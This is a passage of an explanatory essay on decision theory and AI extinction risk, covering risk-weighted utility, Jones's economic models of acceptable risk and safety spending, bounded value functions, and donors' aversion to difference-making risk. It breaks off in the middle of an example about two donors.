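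Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes requires the person-by-person method. Buchak thought we shouldn't subject others to risks they might refuse, and both of these people would refuse the coin flip. If we flip it anyway, we replace each person's judgment about her own welfare with ours, which is also much of what is wrong with paternalism. But a totalist can't use the person-by-person method, because it can favor an option that is certain to produce less total welfare.

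Both methods give the same answer in the hiking example, because the hikers all reach the summit or all fall, so the total is always eight times what each hiker gets. The example therefore doesn't help us decide between the methods. A reader who agrees that the leader should go down may be agreeing with the person-by-person method, which Pettigrew doesn't use.

Someone who isn't a totalist could adopt that method, but Mogensen argues that it fails when we don't know who will exist. To calculate the REU of a person's prospects, we need to know her welfare in every outcome, and she has no welfare in outcomes where she doesn't exist. Nearly everyone who might live in the far future is absent from some outcomes. Mogensen considers three ways around the problem.

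We could count only people who are certain to exist, and treat effects on everyone else as a separate part of morality. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable, but it would make respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

Mogensen finds it incredible to say that someone who never exists has a welfare of zero, since non-existent people have no more of a welfare level than they have a height or weight. A practical objection is that any particular possible person is extremely unlikely to exist, and risk-averse people give very little weight to unlikely gains. Suppose a couple want a child, who will have a 99% chance of a life worth +1 and a 1% chance of a life worth −1. If each child they might conceive has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the one they have, then even at k = 1.2 every possible child's prospects have a negative REU. Under this rule, the couple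 should stay childless even though their child would almost certainly be happy, so the rule is too cautious to guide choices about extinction.

The third way is to calculate each person's REU assuming a particular population exists, add these values, and then apply REU again across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this with three equally likely outcomes, again using r(x) = x².

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
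|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | Doesn't exist |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This method ranks H well below G, though the only difference is that H gives Csaba a life worth living in the third outcome, and it is hard to see how that could make H worse. In G, each outcome has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so the overall value is 4 + r(2/3) × 6, or about 6.67. In H, the second and third outcomes have the same population, so the method treats them as one gamble. In that gamble, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. The gamble is therefore worth 5.25, and the overall value of H is 4 + r(2/3) × 1.25, or about 4.56.

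The problem comes from applying the risk function twice to the same uncertainty, and it arises only because Csaba's existence makes two populations identical. Mogensen knows of no other method that both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population varies, though he doesn't prove that none could work. Until somebody finds one, we can't use the Risk Principle to decide how cautious to be about extinction.

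### Overturning a unanimous preference

Pettigrew anticipated part of this objection with an example in which Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with k = 1.4. We have to choose between two options, A and B, and a fair coin toss determines the outcome of each.

| | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 12 | −8 |
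| Total | 12 | −8 | 13 | −7 |

Ann prefers A, because its expected utility for her is ½ × 12 + ½ × (−8) = 2, compared with 1 from B. Bob also prefers A, because it gives him 0 for certain, while B is worth −8 + (½)^1.4 × 20 to him, or about −0.42. Although both prefer A, total welfare is higher with B whichever way the coin lands, so if we apply REU to total welfare, we have to choose B.

Pettigrew replies that this problem isn't specific to REU. Any plausible decision theory, including expected utility theory, favors B when combined with totalism, because B is certain to produce the better total. He attributes the conflict to Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk. In Mogensen's coin flip, however, the conflict arises even though the two people have the same attitude, because risk aversion about one's own welfare is enough to produce it.

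The reply succeeds as a defense of using REU with totalism, because someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to choose A. But Mogensen's complaint concerns the reason for deferring to other people's attitudes to risk. If we use Ann's and Bob's attitudes out of respect for them, it is strange to use those attitudes to choose the option that neither of them wants.

Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper in a 2023 blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk*. He argues that we have to justify only our risk function to the people affected, not the choice we make with it. Totalism determines how good each outcome is but not which risk function to use, just as it doesn't determine which probabilities to use when reasonable people disagree about them. We can therefore choose a risk function that reflects attitudes we can justify to everyone affected, and still value only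 welfare. If they object that they all preferred the other option, we can reply that they were solving a different problem, because each was considering her own welfare while we were considering the total.

This position is consistent, but it gives a totalist little reason to accept the Risk Principle. Mogensen replies that if promoting good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and several risk functions are equally good for that purpose, then nothing makes the affected people's function better than yours. The requirement to use theirs has to come from respect for persons, and it is hard to believe that such respect covers people's risk functions but ignores what they all want for themselves. In a case like the two policies for Ann and Bob above, the risk function can't even justify ignoring what they want, because total welfare has the same REU under both policies whichever function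 we use.

A risk-neutral totalist can therefore remain risk-neutral about extinction, although Pettigrew's first argument still applies to totalists who are cautious themselves. Under the first of Mogensen's three proposals, people who do think they owe others this kind of respect owe it mainly to people alive now. Being killed by AI would be one of the worst things that could happen to most of those people, so caution on their behalf is usually a reason to prevent it.

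## Diminishing value as another source of risk aversion

Even without a risk function, a totalist can be cautious if each further unit of a good is worth less than the last. The implications for AI depend on which good has diminishing value. It could be one person's consumption, since an extra $1,000 a year does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Diminishing value of this kind makes it hard to justify risking extinction for economic growth. The good could also be the world's total welfare, so that an extra happy life matters less when there are already many. This view removes most of the astronomical value from preventing extinction, but it has consequences a totalist will find hard to accept.

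### How much risk could growth justify?

If AI goes well, it might make everyone far richer. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for that. The paper uses a standard function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). If a person consumes an amount c in a year, the utility of that year is

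u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

The parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Being dead has a utility of 0, and the constant ū raises the utility of ordinary life above 0. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and rises towards 0 as consumption c grows, so utility always stays below ū.

When γ = 2, u(c) = ū − 1/c. Jones sets average US consumption today at c = 1 and, based on the values policymakers put on saving a life, takes a year of life to be worth six years of consumption, so ū = 7. A year at today's standard of living is then worth 6, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7.

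Now suppose we can either stay at today's consumption forever or take a gamble that brings either infinite wealth or extinction. If p is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth 7 × (1 − p), so we should take it only if p is below 1/7, or about 14%. With γ = 3, the cap is 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 8%. With γ = 1, there is no cap, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

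These limits are for an average American. With γ = 2, someone who consumes a quarter as much has a utility of 3, so infinite wealth would more than double it and could justify a risk of up to 57%. A totalist who counts everyone equally should therefore accept more risk for growth than the US figures suggest, though the poor could also gain much from safer kinds of growth.

In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, and the risk of extinction comes all at once when we adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

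| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In another version of the model, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI that adds 10% growth a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption. With γ = 1, society should run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the total risk to about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Getting richer makes their lives more valuable to them, so the risk soon outweighs the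 benefit of more growth. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start at all with either value of γ. Jones says that both yearly risks are made up for illustration.

*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that, with γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, developing AI is worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With γ = 2, the limit is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's.

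Most of this gap comes from the different values the papers put on a year of life. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. If we use Jones's figure and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The near-zero limits are therefore weak evidence that risk-averse people should reject advanced AI unless it is almost perfectly safe.

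All these models maximize expected welfare, so they are risk-neutral about welfare itself. They imply caution only because extra consumption adds so little welfare. A totalist can accept this reasoning, but not the discounting of future welfare, because she counts welfare equally whenever it occurs. Jones shows that as the discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk does too, provided AI doesn't lengthen lives. Ordinary growth would eventually bring nearly all the same benefits, whereas extinction would destroy an endless future. But if growth would stop without AI, the 14% limit for γ = 2 holds however low the discount rate is. For a totalist, then, the acceptable risk depends on whether AI would bring benefits we could never have otherwise or only bring them sooner.

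### When AI also lengthens lives

As the table shows, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This is because the cap on utility applies to each year separately and doesn't limit the value of more years. With the discounting in Jones's model, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable even if nobody gets richer, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

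Caring more about the future now has the opposite effect. When Jones lowers the discount rate far enough, the acceptable risk rises to about 91% for both γ = 2 and γ = 3. This happens because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also tries a version in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%.

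A totalist should be wary of both results. She cares about the total number of good years, however many people share them. If land, energy or other resources limit how many people can live at once, longer lives leave room for fewer births, and the total may hardly change.

The case for taking risks is stronger if we count only people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

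Bostrom also lets extra years of life have diminishing value, using a CRRA parameter of 0.26 from health economics. Someone with this parameter would refuse a coin flip between doubling her remaining lifespan and dying at once, but it lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%. When Bostrom's models allow a delay to make AI safer, diminishing value favors waiting somewhat longer. These results don't apply to totalism, because Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who have far more to lose from extinction than from a few years' delay.

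### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and considers how much to spend on making it safer, which is a different question from whether to build it. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

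The optimal amount also depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. It also assumes that unlimited spending would eliminate half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, spending should be 8.3%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

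These numbers are very high, and nobody knows how effective such spending would be. Jones therefore runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The average optimal amount is 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is too small or spending reduces it too little. In 65%, the optimal amount is at least 1% of GDP.

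Diminishing value lowers the recommended spending in this model because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. If every cut hurt equally and the value of life were held fixed, the baseline figure would be about 21% rather than 15.8%. Diminishing value therefore limits how much we should give up to make our lives safer, even though it also makes us reluctant to risk them for growth.

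*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that with γ = 1, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. But in that scenario consumption grows by 30% a year, so it would return to its starting level after about seven years. The figure is also the most society should pay to eliminate the risk, whereas Jones calculates how much to spend when spending only reduces it.

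### Diminishing value of total welfare

So far, we have assumed that each happy life adds the same amount of value however many others there are. Suppose instead that we maximize the expected value of f(W), where W is the world's total welfare and f is a function that flattens out as W grows. If f also has an upper limit, no future can be worth more than that limit, however many people live in it.

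A simple bounded example is f(W) = W / (W + 10¹²), which never exceeds 1. In Pettigrew's model, leaving out the long miserable future, the middling future contains 10¹¹ years of excellent life and the long happy one contains 10¹⁹. The long happy future has 100 million times as much welfare, but its value under f is about 1 and the middling future's is about 0.09, so it is only 11 times as good. When value is proportional to welfare, the long happy future accounts for 99.9% of the value of a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Under f, it accounts for about 0.01%, and making it larger would hardly change that.

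With this function, the donation is worth about 160 times as much as saving 100 children, down from about 144,000 times originally. The case for preventing extinction still holds, but only because prevention makes a modestly good future more likely, much as it did under REU.

### Depending on ancient Egypt

Under these functions, unlike under expected total welfare, the comparison depends on how much welfare already exists. The table shows how many times better the donation is than saving the children when we count only the welfare in Pettigrew's model, when we add 10¹² years of excellent life in the past, and when we instead add 10²⁰ years in distant alien civilizations.

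| Function of total welfare | Only the model's welfare | With 10¹² years in the past | With 10²⁰ years elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare itself | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Square root | 11 | 240 | 141,000 |
| Logarithm | 0.03 | 150 | 138,000 |
| Bounded, as above | 160 | 150 | 131,000 |

If we use the logarithm and ignore the past, saving the children is about 33 times better than preventing extinction, because there is so little welfare if humanity soon dies out that 7,000 more years make a large proportional difference. Counting about 600,000 years of past happiness, which is what ten thousand people might enjoy in their lifetimes, is enough to reverse the choice. If there is a vast amount of welfare elsewhere, all the functions come close to expected total welfare, because even the long happy future covers only a short, nearly straight piece of each function's curve.

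The donor can't affect the past or the aliens, so it is strange that she should have to know about them. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes this objection to theories that refuse to trade a modest guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large one. Wilkinson argues that avoiding such trades makes our rankings depend on remote events we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. *Summary*, a post condensing the paper, states the principle at stake: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we add the same fixed outcome to both.

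Concave functions of the form f(W) = 1 − e^(−W/K), where K is a constant, do satisfy that principle. Adding a known amount of welfare to every outcome shrinks all the gaps between their values by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. But these functions fall extremely steeply for negative totals. If K is 10¹² years, Pettigrew's long miserable future gets a negative value more than four million digits long. Even a one-in-a-trillion increase in its probability would outweigh everything else, so the donor should want extinction to come sooner.

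Someone might reply that f should apply only to welfare we can still affect. Then we wouldn't need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, but we would give up the idea that welfare counts equally whenever and wherever it occurs. The value of a new life would also depend on where we draw the line between what we can affect and what we can't.

Bounded functions also lead to extreme caution when things are going well. With the function above, someone who is sure of a future containing 10¹⁸ years of excellent life would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of losing it all, whatever she stood to gain. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that permit this kind of choice "timid". They prove that any theory that isn't timid must either be "reckless", recommending that we give up any sure thing for a chance of a large enough gain, however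 tiny the chance, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Both alternatives are also unattractive, and maximizing expected total welfare is reckless, so timidity alone isn't a decisive reason to reject a bounded function.

### Which curvature a totalist can accept

A totalist can accept that consumption has diminishing value without changing her view. How much a higher income improves someone's life is a factual question about welfare. Totalism only requires adding up the resulting welfare, so two equally good lives are still worth twice as much as one.

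She can't say the same about total welfare. If f measures how good outcomes are, the ten-billionth happy life adds less value than the first, which contradicts totalism. She could treat f as a rule for making decisions instead, and still say that each life adds equally to the goodness of the world. This is consistent, since f ranks certain outcomes in the same order as their totals, but when she faces a risk, her choice will usually depend on how many happy people lived long ago. REU is a better option for a totalist who wants to be cautious, because adding a known amount of past welfare to every outcome raises the REU of every option equally. (Uncertainty about the rest of the world can still affect her choice.)

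A decision-maker can readily accept that extra wealth improves a person's life less as that person gets richer. This gives her a good reason not to risk extinction merely to make people richer. But it gives her no reason to care less about the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives, because it limits how good one person's life can become, not how many good lives there can be.

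## Aversion to risk in the difference one makes

Concave utility and risk-weighting both make people cautious about how the world turns out, but many donors who hesitate over AI safety worry that their own money will almost certainly achieve nothing. Someone who dislikes the risk of making no difference has a strong reason to give elsewhere, even if she agrees that giving to AI safety does far more good on average.

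### What counts as making a difference

Greaves and colleagues define the difference you make as how much better the outcome is if you act than if you do nothing. You can therefore directly cause something good without making a positive difference. In their example, a child is drowning in a pond and there is only space for one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta wants to be the one who does good, so she jumps in before he can. She directly causes the rescue, but the difference she makes is negative because the child would have been better off if she had stayed out.

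The comparative definition suits philanthropy better, because donors rarely cause anything directly. Greaves and colleagues mention an animal lover who could work in a shelter or take a job in a bank and pay for three shelter workers. The bank job makes the bigger difference, though it involves no contact with animals. By the same definition, an AI safety researcher who solves a problem a week before someone else would have makes very little difference.

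### Evie and Mustafa

Evie, an imaginary donor in the paper, has $1,000 to give. She is convinced that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but she thinks the chance that her $1,000 will decide whether humanity survives may be as low as one in a trillion trillion. She is therefore tempted to give to a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. Aversion to difference-making risk supports giving to the health charity.

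Evie's figure of one in a trillion trillion is probably too pessimistic. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, $1,000 has about a 1-in-100-billion chance of being decisive, which is ten trillion times Evie's figure but still tiny.

Even if extinction from AI is fairly likely, what matters here is the chance that your own act changes the result. The online post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* illustrates this with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin to land on heaven in return for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the stranger is almost certainly lying. The post argues that the chance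 of changing the result is reasonably high in AI safety, since most people are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

The same aversion favors spreading gifts across charities. Mustafa, another donor in the paper, is choosing between a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria and one that treats children for parasitic worms so that they can go to school. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two uncertainties are independent, splitting his money between the charities instead of giving it all to one lowers the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to 25%.

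Suppose each half of Mustafa's money does 1 unit of good if the charity that receives it works. With r(x) = x², giving everything to one charity is worth ¼ × 2 = 0.5, and splitting is worth 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. He should still split even if the bed nets do up to 50% more good than the deworming when they work.

Splitting donations doesn't help much with AI safety, however. Two small gifts to different AI safety projects have roughly the same combined chance of being decisive as one larger gift. If Evie gives half her money to AI safety and half to health, she loses half of a fairly reliable benefit, and the money she gives to AI safety will still almost certainly do nothing.

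### One gift under both kinds of caution

The two kinds of risk aversion can lead to very different evaluations of the same gift. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10% and survival is worth 10¹⁶ life-years, which is a century each for the 10¹⁴ people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. One gift lowers the risk by one in a billion, and the alternative adds one life-year for certain.

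| Value in life-years, with r(x) = x² for the risk-averse rules | Gift to reduce extinction risk | Sure gift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| Outcome risk aversion | about 18,000,000 | 1 |
| Difference-making risk aversion | 0.01 | 1 |

Someone averse to outcome risk considers humanity's chance of survival, which the gift raises from 0.9 to 0.900000001. With a 10% risk of extinction, their risk aversion multiplies the gift's expected value by 1.8, as before.

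Someone who is averse to difference-making risk looks at the chance that the gift is decisive. With a probability of one in a billion, humanity survives because of her and she has added 10¹⁶ life-years. Otherwise she has added nothing:

r(0.000000001) × 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 0.01

Both people use the same risk function but apply it to different probabilities. The curve x² is steep near 0.9, so a small increase in the chance of survival gets extra weight. It is almost flat near 0, so a one-in-a-billion chance of being decisive gets almost no weight. The two valuations differ by a factor of nearly two billion.

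The difference-making calculation doesn't depend on the starting risk of extinction. Whether that risk is 1% or 90%, the gift is worth 0.01 life-years as long as its chance of being decisive stays the same. Difference-making risk aversion discounts the value of prevention whenever the donor is unlikely to make a difference, even if a good future is certain once we avoid extinction. Outcome risk aversion discounted it heavily only when that value came from a very unlikely future.

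With milder aversion (k = 1.5), the extinction gift is worth about 316 life-years, as much as saving four or five small children. It is worth more than the sure life-year for any k below 16/9, or about 1.8.

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy asks whether work on existential risk is valuable only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or whether lowering the probability is valuable in itself. If lowering the probability counts, a donor who knows that her gift lowers it by one in a billion has made a difference worth ten million life-years for certain, and risk aversion does not reduce that value. If she thinks instead that the gift has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100 million and a 90% chance of doing nothing, it is worth a million life-years at k = 2, which is a tenfold discount instead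 of a billionfold one.

Many people who work on AI safety probably think of their achievements this way. But this is awkward for a totalist, because if humanity dies out anyway, having made extinction slightly less likely adds no welfare to the world.

### Is "doing nothing" a clear baseline?

These calculations all compare a gift with doing nothing. For a donor with spare cash, Greaves and colleagues take doing nothing to mean something like leaving the money in the bank or spending it on very expensive coffee. What counts as doing nothing is less clear for someone whose money is already being used for something.

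Suppose two donors have standing orders, one for the sure life-year in the illustration and the other for the gift to AI safety. Both have k = 2, and each considers switching to the other's charity, treating her existing payment as the baseline. If the health donor switches, she will almost certainly lose one life-year, with a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10¹⁶. She values the switch at −0.99. If the AI safety donor switches, she will almost certainly gain one life-year, but with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹⁶. She values the switch at about −20 million, so both donors keep their standing orders.

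The same attitude to risk therefore favors health for one donor and AI safety for the other, only because they set up their bank accounts differently. Both should choose health if we insist that they compare their options with keeping the money, but we would need a reason to use that baseline when neither donor is considering keeping it.

One could also drop the baseline and compare each pair of options directly, but Greaves and colleagues say that this leads to cycles, where a donor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They accept the "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument, since their main objection is that this kind of risk aversion isn't benevolent. But if nobody can say what doing nothing means, or why it should matter morally, that is already an objection to any attitude that depends on the baseline.

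### When safety work might do harm

In the cases considered so far, a gift at worst had no effect. But AI safety work might also make a catastrophe more likely, and the best-known worry is that it speeds up AI development. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) notes that people once raised this concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. They now raise it about interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and about tests of what models can do. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

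Safety work could also backfire by solving the wrong problems. *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on the subject, includes the writer Wei Dai's argument that solving problems company leaders and governments can easily understand brings forward the release of a powerful AI, because they are unlikely to release it while such a problem remains unsolved. That leaves less time for problems they can't see. The compilation also includes a warning from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that alignment research might give people a false sense of security or draw them away from an approach that would have worked.

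Some techniques might reduce one danger while increasing another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that methods for giving people fine-grained control over AI systems can also help malicious users. It proposes looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without providing this control.

None of this shows that AI safety work is harmful on balance. Schmied guesses, with little confidence, that there is a 60% chance it has done more good than harm so far. Karnofsky calls AI safety "a great cause to work in", but thinks the odds that his work does good rather than harm are "worse than 51/49".

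An expected-value maximizer can accept odds like these if the stakes are high enough, but difference-making risk aversion makes accepting them almost impossible. Suppose the gift in the illustration still lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion overall, but has a 3-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a 2-in-a-billion chance of causing it.

| Value in life-years, with r(x) = x² for the risk-averse rules | Can't do harm | Might do harm |
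|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 million | 10 million |
| Outcome risk aversion | 18 million | 18 million |
| Difference-making risk aversion | 0.01 | −40 million |

Nothing has changed for someone averse to outcome risk, because humanity's overall chance of survival is the same. But for someone averse to difference-making risk, causing extinction is now the worst possible result. At k = 2, they give its probability double weight, while still giving almost no weight to the chance of preventing extinction.

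With these odds, the gift becomes worse than doing nothing once k reaches about 1.02, which is slightly less caution than Sheila the birdwatcher needs to choose the certain 49 species. If the gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, then to be no worse than doing nothing it must be about 47,000 times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it at k = 1.5, and 2 billion times as likely at k = 2. Using a more detailed model, Rethink Priorities similarly found that even a little aversion of this kind made the riskier projects on existential risk worse than doing nothing.

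This result is weaker if changes in probability count as differences. Suppose the gift has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 5 in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The gift is then better than doing nothing as long as r(0.6) is above ½, which holds for k up to about 1.36. If the chances are instead 51% and 49%, the limit on k falls to about 1.03.

If a donor responds by giving to a health charity, that gift might backfire too. Greaves and colleagues note that such programs also have extremely uncertain effects on the further future. Suppose a gift saves 25 children, adding about 1,750 life-years. At k = 2, the gift is worse than doing nothing if its chance of leading to extinction through some long chain of events is more than about 1 in 11 trillion. A risk-neutral donor could say that the gift is just as likely to prevent extinction. A donor with k = 2 gives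 that possibility almost no weight, so she should keep her money.

Hardly anyone wants to go that far. A donor could reasonably ignore remote harms that nobody can describe and still worry that safety work might speed up AI, because people can explain how that would happen and point to examples. But then her choice depends on a judgment about which harms to take seriously, and that judgment doesn't come from the risk function.

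### Large funders and governments

Evie's problem is partly that she has only $1,000. A larger budget has a better chance of being decisive, and under difference-making risk aversion the value of that chance grows faster than the budget. With r(x) = x², if ten times the money is ten times as likely to be decisive, it is a hundred times as valuable.

The table compares AI safety with malaria nets at different budgets and leaves out the possibility of harm. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what each kind of spending achieves, on the assumption that the effects are proportional to the amount spent. Survival is again worth 10¹⁶ life-years.

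| Budget | Chance of preventing extinction | Malaria nets, life-years | AI safety, k = 1.5 | AI safety, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in a billion | 1,750 | 316 | 0.01 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 175,000 | 316,000 | 100 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 17.5 million | 316 million | 1 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.75 billion | 316 billion | 10 billion |

At k = 1.5, AI safety becomes the better choice at about $3 million, which many foundations could afford. At k = 2, the threshold is about $17.5 billion. These thresholds are rough, since nobody could spend $100 billion on malaria nets as effectively as the first $100,000, and the same is probably true of AI safety. But they show that a moderate aversion to difference-making risk can rule out AI safety for an ordinary donor but allow it for a large foundation.

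So it matters who counts as the donor. Suppose 10,000 people with k = 1.5 have $100,000 each. If they decide separately, each should buy malaria nets. If they pool their money and care about the difference they make together, they should spend the whole $1 billion on AI safety, which they now value 18 times as much as the nets. The total money and what it could achieve are the same in both cases. One commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* similarly argues that a tiny chance of success is no reason to refuse to act when many such actions together would greatly reduce the risk.

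Greaves and colleagues doubt that there is a good reason to stop at any particular group. If two donors should care about the difference they make together, perhaps everyone should care about the difference that everyone makes together, which is close to caring about how the world turns out.

A government may not need to pool its efforts with anyone. If it could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would have a 5% chance of being decisive. With k = 2, that chance is worth 2.5 × 10¹³ life-years, which is 20 times less than its expected value, whereas the donor's one-in-a-billion chance was discounted by a factor of a billion. So if a government can make a large difference to the risk, this aversion doesn't justify ignoring AI safety.

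The possibility of harm still matters for a government. At k = 2, a government with a 1% chance of preventing extinction has to be about 200 times as likely to prevent it as to cause it. That ratio is far lower than the 2 billion to 1 an individual donor would need, but it is still demanding for a policy that might speed up an arms race or hand control of AI to a few people. If the odds of preventing extinction rather than causing it are only 3 to 2, no budget is large enough to make the policy better than doing nothing.

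## Whether a benevolent donor may care about her own difference

A donor can consistently care about the difference she herself makes, and many people seem to. But Greaves and colleagues argue that this isn't benevolence, because a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. They don't claim that every other preference is immoral, but donors who want to make a difference usually believe they are acting out of benevolence. The argument should especially worry a totalist donor, who set out to care only about total welfare.

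Even without any uncertainty, wanting to make a big difference can lead to strange hopes. Jon can join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who always wants to make the biggest difference should hope for the severe landslide. But a patient wouldn't hope for a disease that will shorten her life by 14 years rather than by one just because treating the worse disease restores more years. Jon can't control the landslide, so his odd preference never affects what he does, whereas aversion to risk in one's own difference does affect what people do.

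### Choosing the worse gamble

The first argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads, because both give the same chance of winning at least $1 and only the second gives any chance of winning $2.

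Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated option. *Exceeding Expectations* explains that however good a dominated option might turn out to be, the alternative is at least as likely to turn out that good. Expected utility theory and REU both rule out choosing a dominated option when the donor applies the theory to the value of the world.

Suppose a donor has three options, and the value of the world depends on a fair coin flip. The number x is positive and may be small.

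| | World if heads | World if tails | Her difference if heads | Her difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, B stochastically dominates A. Both give an even chance of a world worth 10, but otherwise the world is worth 20 under A and 20 + x under B. A donor who is risk-averse about her own difference can still prefer A, because A is sure to add 10 while B might add nothing. With r(p) = p², she values A at 10 and B at ¼ × (20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. If x is 19, she gives up an even chance of a world worth 39 for an even chance of a world worth 20, and the chance of a world worth 10 stays the same. With r(p) = p^1.5, which is less risk-averse, she still chooses A for any x below about 8.

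The limit is also 20 for a donor whose utility is the square root of the difference she makes. (The 2022 working paper gives 2.5 for this case. That figure fits a variant Greaves has used in a talk, in which B also adds x if the coin lands heads.)

The donor could reply that we measure a difference separately for heads and for tails, and that B isn't better than A in both cases. That is true, but it gives a totalist no reason to choose A, because nobody's welfare depends on which side of the coin goes with which result.

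### Two careful donors

In the second argument, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between two projects. Safe saves two lives for certain but also does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky has an even chance of saving four people or nobody. The two Risky projects depend on the same event in opposite ways, so if both donors choose Risky, one will save four people and the other nobody.

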